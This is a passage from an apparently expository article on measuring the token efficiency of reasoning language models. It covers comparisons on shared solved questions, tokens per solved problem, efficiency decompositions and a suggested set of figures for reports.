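One fix is to compare lengths only on questions that every model answers correctly. Tang and colleagues did this when they compared Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a trillion-parameter model they trained to reason without any human-written examples, with four other large models: GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. They kept only the AIME problems that all five got right. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens on these problems, less than half as many as the others.

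The restriction is useful because the models differ in accuracy. On the 2026 AIME, Ring scored 92.5% after its second stage of reinforcement learning, GLM-5.1 95.3% and Kimi K2.6 96.4%. The more accurate models probably solved a few problems that Ring usually couldn't, and long solutions to those would have raised their C. The result is also plausible because, partway through training, Tang and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own shortest correct response to each question, after removing passages that it classified as redundant.

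Different tokenizers are unlikely to account for a factor of two. When Kaiser and colleagues counted characters instead of tokens, no model moved more than one place in their efficiency ranking. The effort setting matters more. The final version of Ring has three modes, which averaged 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens in Tang and colleagues' main tests and scored 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4% on the 2026 AIME. The same model could look very concise or very wordy depending on the mode, so a comparison like this needs to state which mode was used.

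Comparing models only on the questions they all solve favors easy questions, because one failure by any model removes a question. If five models each solve 90% of a benchmark, the questions that all five solve make up between 50% and 90% of it, and the ones left out are mostly hard. Models also write the most on hard questions, where compression could save the most.

The result can also depend on which models take part. Suppose models A and B both solve the same 60 easy and 20 hard questions:

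| Model | Tokens per easy question | Tokens per hard question | Average on all 80 | Average on the 60 easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| B | 2,600 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 2,600 |

B is more concise than A on the 80 questions both models solve. If a researcher adds a weak third model that solves only the easy questions, the shared set shrinks to 60, and A is more concise than B on those 60, although neither model has changed. A before-and-after comparison of one model largely avoids this problem because it involves only two versions.

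Researchers who sample several responses per question must also decide what counts as solved. Requiring only one correct response keeps more questions than requiring all of them to be correct, which leaves only the easiest, but the comparison can then be skewed again by which attempts succeed. If a model used to solve a question in two of 16 attempts and now solves it in 12, the ten additional successes may be long attempts that would previously have failed. The average length of correct responses to that question could then rise even though the model now reasons more briefly in the attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

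The same-question length gap that Yi and colleagues measured can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't reveal whether training shortened the successes.

### Alternatives that keep more of the benchmark

In *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, the AI company Nous Research reduces the selection problem by using questions that nearly every model can answer. It used five trivial knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles, all solvable within 30,000 tokens. For each question, it divided a model's token count by that of a reference group of closed models that use few tokens, then averaged the ratios. A question that needs 300 tokens therefore counts as much as one that needs 10,000. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones.

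On one 2023 AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. But Nous Research had to leave out the harder AIME problems because some models would have needed more than 30,000 tokens for them. On the logic puzzles, success rates varied widely between models, so the token counts for those puzzles again mix right and wrong answers.

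Another option is to keep the hard questions and adjust for the work they need. Kaiser and colleagues divide each response's length by a measure of its question's workload, such as the number of conditions and updates a solver has to process. They do this for all responses, but it would also work for correct ones alone. In the example where a model gains 20 hard questions, suppose a hard question takes four times as much work as an easy one. The average for correct responses then falls 15%, from 2,000 tokens per unit of work to 1,700, whereas the unadjusted C rises 60%.

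The difficulty is measuring the workload. On CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues' main benchmark, the workload is known because a program generates the puzzles. Where it isn't known, they use the length of a correct response by the most token-efficient model that solved the question. This gives similar model rankings, but it depends on which models are available, much as a shared solved set does.

Even on identical questions, a shorter response doesn't by itself show that a model reasons better. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) compared finished responses by OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low and medium effort with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. The low- and medium-effort responses were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. In a related comparison at 512 tokens, most of their advantage came from more of them having finished, and the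 differences between unfinished responses were small and mixed. At lower effort, the models mainly settled on an answer sooner, and high effort could still reach higher accuracy when responses were allowed to finish.

Carlon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, among other measures, correct completion before a deadline, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly within a given number of tokens. Every question stays in the denominator, so two versions of a model are compared on the same questions. In the invented case where the model improves, the share rises from zero to 60% at 1,800 tokens and from 60% to 80% at 8,000. In the case where it stops solving the hard questions, the share stays at 60% at 2,000 tokens and falls from 80% to 60% at 8,000.

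In one experiment, an instruction to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer raised Qwen3-14B's correct completion at 512 tokens from 18.2% to 31.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This measure deserves wider use, but describing a model with it requires several deadlines, and it counts a failure that took 8,000 tokens the same as one that took 80,000.

### Tokens per solved problem

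To include the cost of failures, an evaluator can divide all the tokens generated on a benchmark by the number of problems solved. With one response per problem, this is M/a, the mean output length divided by the accuracy. It can also be written in terms of C and W:

tokens per solved problem = C + [(1 − a) / a] × W

The fraction (1 − a)/a is the average number of failures per success. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing optimization algorithms, uses the same formula to estimate the expected cost of restarting an algorithm until it succeeds.

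The small DeepSeek model has 30% accuracy on AIME, with several attempts per problem, so it fails 2.33 times on average for each success. The formula gives 7,462 + 2.33 × 14,269, or about 40,800 tokens per correct response, and the successful response accounts for only 18% of this. On MATH500, the same model uses about 5,900 tokens per correct response, and the successful response accounts for 60%.

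*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation in dollars, separately for each problem. It divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. The result is the expected cost of a correct solution if attempts are independent and somebody can recognize a right answer. A programmer with good tests can do that, but a student who doesn't know the answer to an AIME problem generally can't.

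The order of averaging also matters. Suppose every attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on one question and 10% on another. The expected number of tokens per correct answer is about 11,000 for the first question and 100,000 for the second, which average to roughly 56,000. Pooling equal numbers of attempts at each question gives an accuracy of 50% and only 20,000 tokens per correct answer, because 90% of the correct answers come from the easier question.

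If a model never solves a problem, its cost per correct answer is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore let a human expert do the work instead, at an estimated fee. With that option, the expected cost per problem on the 2024 AIME was $2.03 with o3-mini available and $14.01 with GPT-4o, which reasons less and fails more. On two-digit addition, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama-3.1-8B. These models and prices are old, but they illustrate how a model that is cheaper per attempt can cost either more or less per correct answer, depending on the task.

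HorizonMath provides a more recent example, from a benchmark where nearly every response fails:

| Model | Problems solved, of 113 | Mean output length | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 37,100 | 322,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort, in OpenAI's Codex agent | 10 | 31,400 | 355,000 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 40,600 | 573,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 22,200 | 836,000 |
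| Kimi K3 | 3 | 48,400 | 1,821,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 61,800 | 2,328,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80,300 | 3,025,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 61,300 | 3,463,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 58,900 | 6,656,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the shortest responses of all, yet it used 2.6 times as many tokens per solved problem as GPT-5.6 Sol Max. About 98% of Gemini's tokens went into failures. (One sentence in Wang, Motwani and colleagues' paper credits GPT-5.6 Sol Max with 15 solved problems, but the figure of 322,000 fits the 13 they give elsewhere.)

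Tokens per solved problem is a noisy measure when successes are rare. With the same total output, Gemini's figure would be 627,000 if it had solved one more problem and 1.25 million if it had solved one fewer. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol Max is probably real, since Gemini solved three problems and Sol Max solved 13. The order of the two GPT-5.6 configurations is much less certain.

Averages across benchmarks can also be misleading. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) tests a prompt that has a model write down the governing equations before solving a problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model used 22,922 tokens per correct answer with this prompt, 23.2% fewer than with a plain one. About 95% of the net saving came from one olympiad benchmark, where tokens per correct answer fell from 51,929 to 25,517. On another olympiad benchmark, they rose by 4%. The average mostly reflects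 the two benchmarks where correct answers take the most tokens.

Excluding problems that a model rarely solves can also reintroduce selection effects, even when a study counts failed runs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares human and machine effort on computational mathematics problems from the Project Euler website. It includes the tokens of failed runs in the machine's effort, but its main fit leaves out problems that a model solves less than half the time. For GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, the fitted slope of machine effort against human effort was 0.752 when the minimum solve rate was 25% and 0.510 when it was 75%. Both slopes are below 1, as the study's conclusion requires, but the size of the effect depends on which problems are included.

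Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, address the related question of when reasoning justifies the extra tokens. Their Token Economy Score divides the accuracy gained by using a reasoning model, in percentage points, by the factor by which the output grows. A five-point gain for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even, though they acknowledge this is a convention. On GPQA-Diamond, raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points of accuracy and lowered the score from 1.15 to 0.68.

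Failures and malfunctions both affect this score through the mean output length. Wani and colleagues excluded one comparison because Grok 4.20 recorded 870,000 output tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it. They suspect the non-reasoning version failed to stop or got stuck in a loop.

No measure of this kind can replace accuracy. In the ExpThink experiments on the 2024 AIME, the recommended model used about 18,600 tokens per correct response, and the version trained with no reward for correct but long responses used about 19,100. Yet the recommended model was right more than three times as often.

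### Dividing efficiency into parts

Correct answers per token is the same measure turned upside down, and Kaiser and colleagues divide it into parts to find out why a model is inefficient. Their score is the number of correct answers per 1,000 output tokens:

score = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness given completion / mean output length

The completion rate is the share of responses that finish within the token limit. Correctness given completion is the share of finished responses that are right. Accuracy is the product of the two, because an unfinished response counts as wrong.

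Among the 25 models on CogniLoad, o3 had the highest score, 0.153, or one correct answer for about 6,600 tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 92% compared with 89%, but wrote more and scored 0.134. Near the bottom, three models had almost the same score for different reasons:

| Model | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | Completion rate | Correctness given completion | Mean output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
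| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.031 | 100% | 35% | 11,060 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.031 | 79% | 58% | 15,046 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0.030 | 100% | 6% | 2,048 |

MiMo writes little and is nearly always wrong, so making it more concise would be pointless. EXAONE always finishes but writes over five times as much. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is right more often when it finishes, but it hits the limit on about a fifth of the puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that such a model needs loop detection or better management of its token budget.

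The parts multiply, so they can also explain the gap between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had nearly equal accuracy, but Gemini's score was less than half as high. Gemini's lower completion rate (77% compared with 98%) multiplies its score by 0.79 relative to o4-mini's. Its higher correctness given completion (97% compared with 78%) multiplies the score by 1.24, and its greater mean length multiplies it by 0.43. Together, these factors make Gemini's score 0.42 times o4-mini's.

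Kaiser and colleagues' figures suggest that Gemini loses more to length than to truncation, although they describe truncation as its dominant loss. Relative to o3, Gemini's lower completion rate multiplies its score by 0.79, and its greater mean length multiplies it by 0.41. Truncation explains some of the extra length, since responses that reach the limit are long. But Gemini also wrote more than twice as much as o3 when it answered correctly, averaging 11,817 tokens to o3's 5,351.

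That last comparison comes from a separate table, because the mean output length in the score still includes both right and wrong responses. For example, two models could each be right 60% of the time and finish every response. If one averages 4,000 tokens when right and 9,000 when wrong, and the other averages 6,000 either way, they match on every part of the score, even though the first model's correct responses are a third shorter.

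The separate table also shows the length gap. Excluding truncated responses, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones across the 25 models. Only Qwen3-1.7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave wrong answers that were clearly shorter than their right ones. GPT-5 had the largest ratio, at 1.86, the opposite of its pattern on KAIO. Kaiser and colleagues nevertheless leave C and W out of their recommended minimum, which consists of accuracy, the score, mean output length, completion rate and correctness given completion.

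### A minimal report

C and W require no more data than the figures Kaiser and colleagues recommend: whether each response was right, how many tokens it used and whether the limit cut it off. For each model and benchmark, a paper on compression could reasonably provide these seven figures:

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? |
| Correct length, C | How long are the responses that succeed? |
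| Wrong length, W | How long does the model continue when it fails? |
| Truncation rate | How many responses did the limit cut off? |
| Token limit | How long could a response have been? |
| Same-question comparison, on the shared solved set | Did solutions to the same questions become shorter? |
| Tokens per solved problem | How much output does a right answer cost, including failures? |

The two invented cases illustrate why no single row is enough. Suppose every failure takes 12,000 tokens and the limit is high enough that nothing is truncated:

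| | Gains hard questions: before | After | Loses hard questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 2,000 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| W | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Length on the shared solved set | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per solved problem | 10,000 | 6,200 | 6,500 | 10,000 |

Anyone judging by C alone would get both cases wrong. The same-question comparison correctly shows a 20% reduction in one case and none in the other, but it doesn't reflect the gain or loss of 20 hard questions. Tokens per solved problem does reflect that change, but it doesn't distinguish greater accuracy from shorter responses.

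The list leaves out mean output length because readers can calculate it from accuracy, C and W. When there is one response per problem, they can also calculate tokens per solved problem from those three, but reporting it saves them the arithmetic. With repeated sampling, the paper should say whether it divides by distinct problems solved or by correct responses, because a problem solved on ten attempts could count once or ten times.

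Papers should also report how many correct responses C averages over and, for the same-question comparison, the number of questions and the rule for counting one as solved. On a 30-problem benchmark, either average may depend on a handful of problems. The best supplement is a file with one line per response, giving the question, the grade, the token count and whether the response was truncated. Other researchers could then recompute the set of questions every model solved whenever they add a model.
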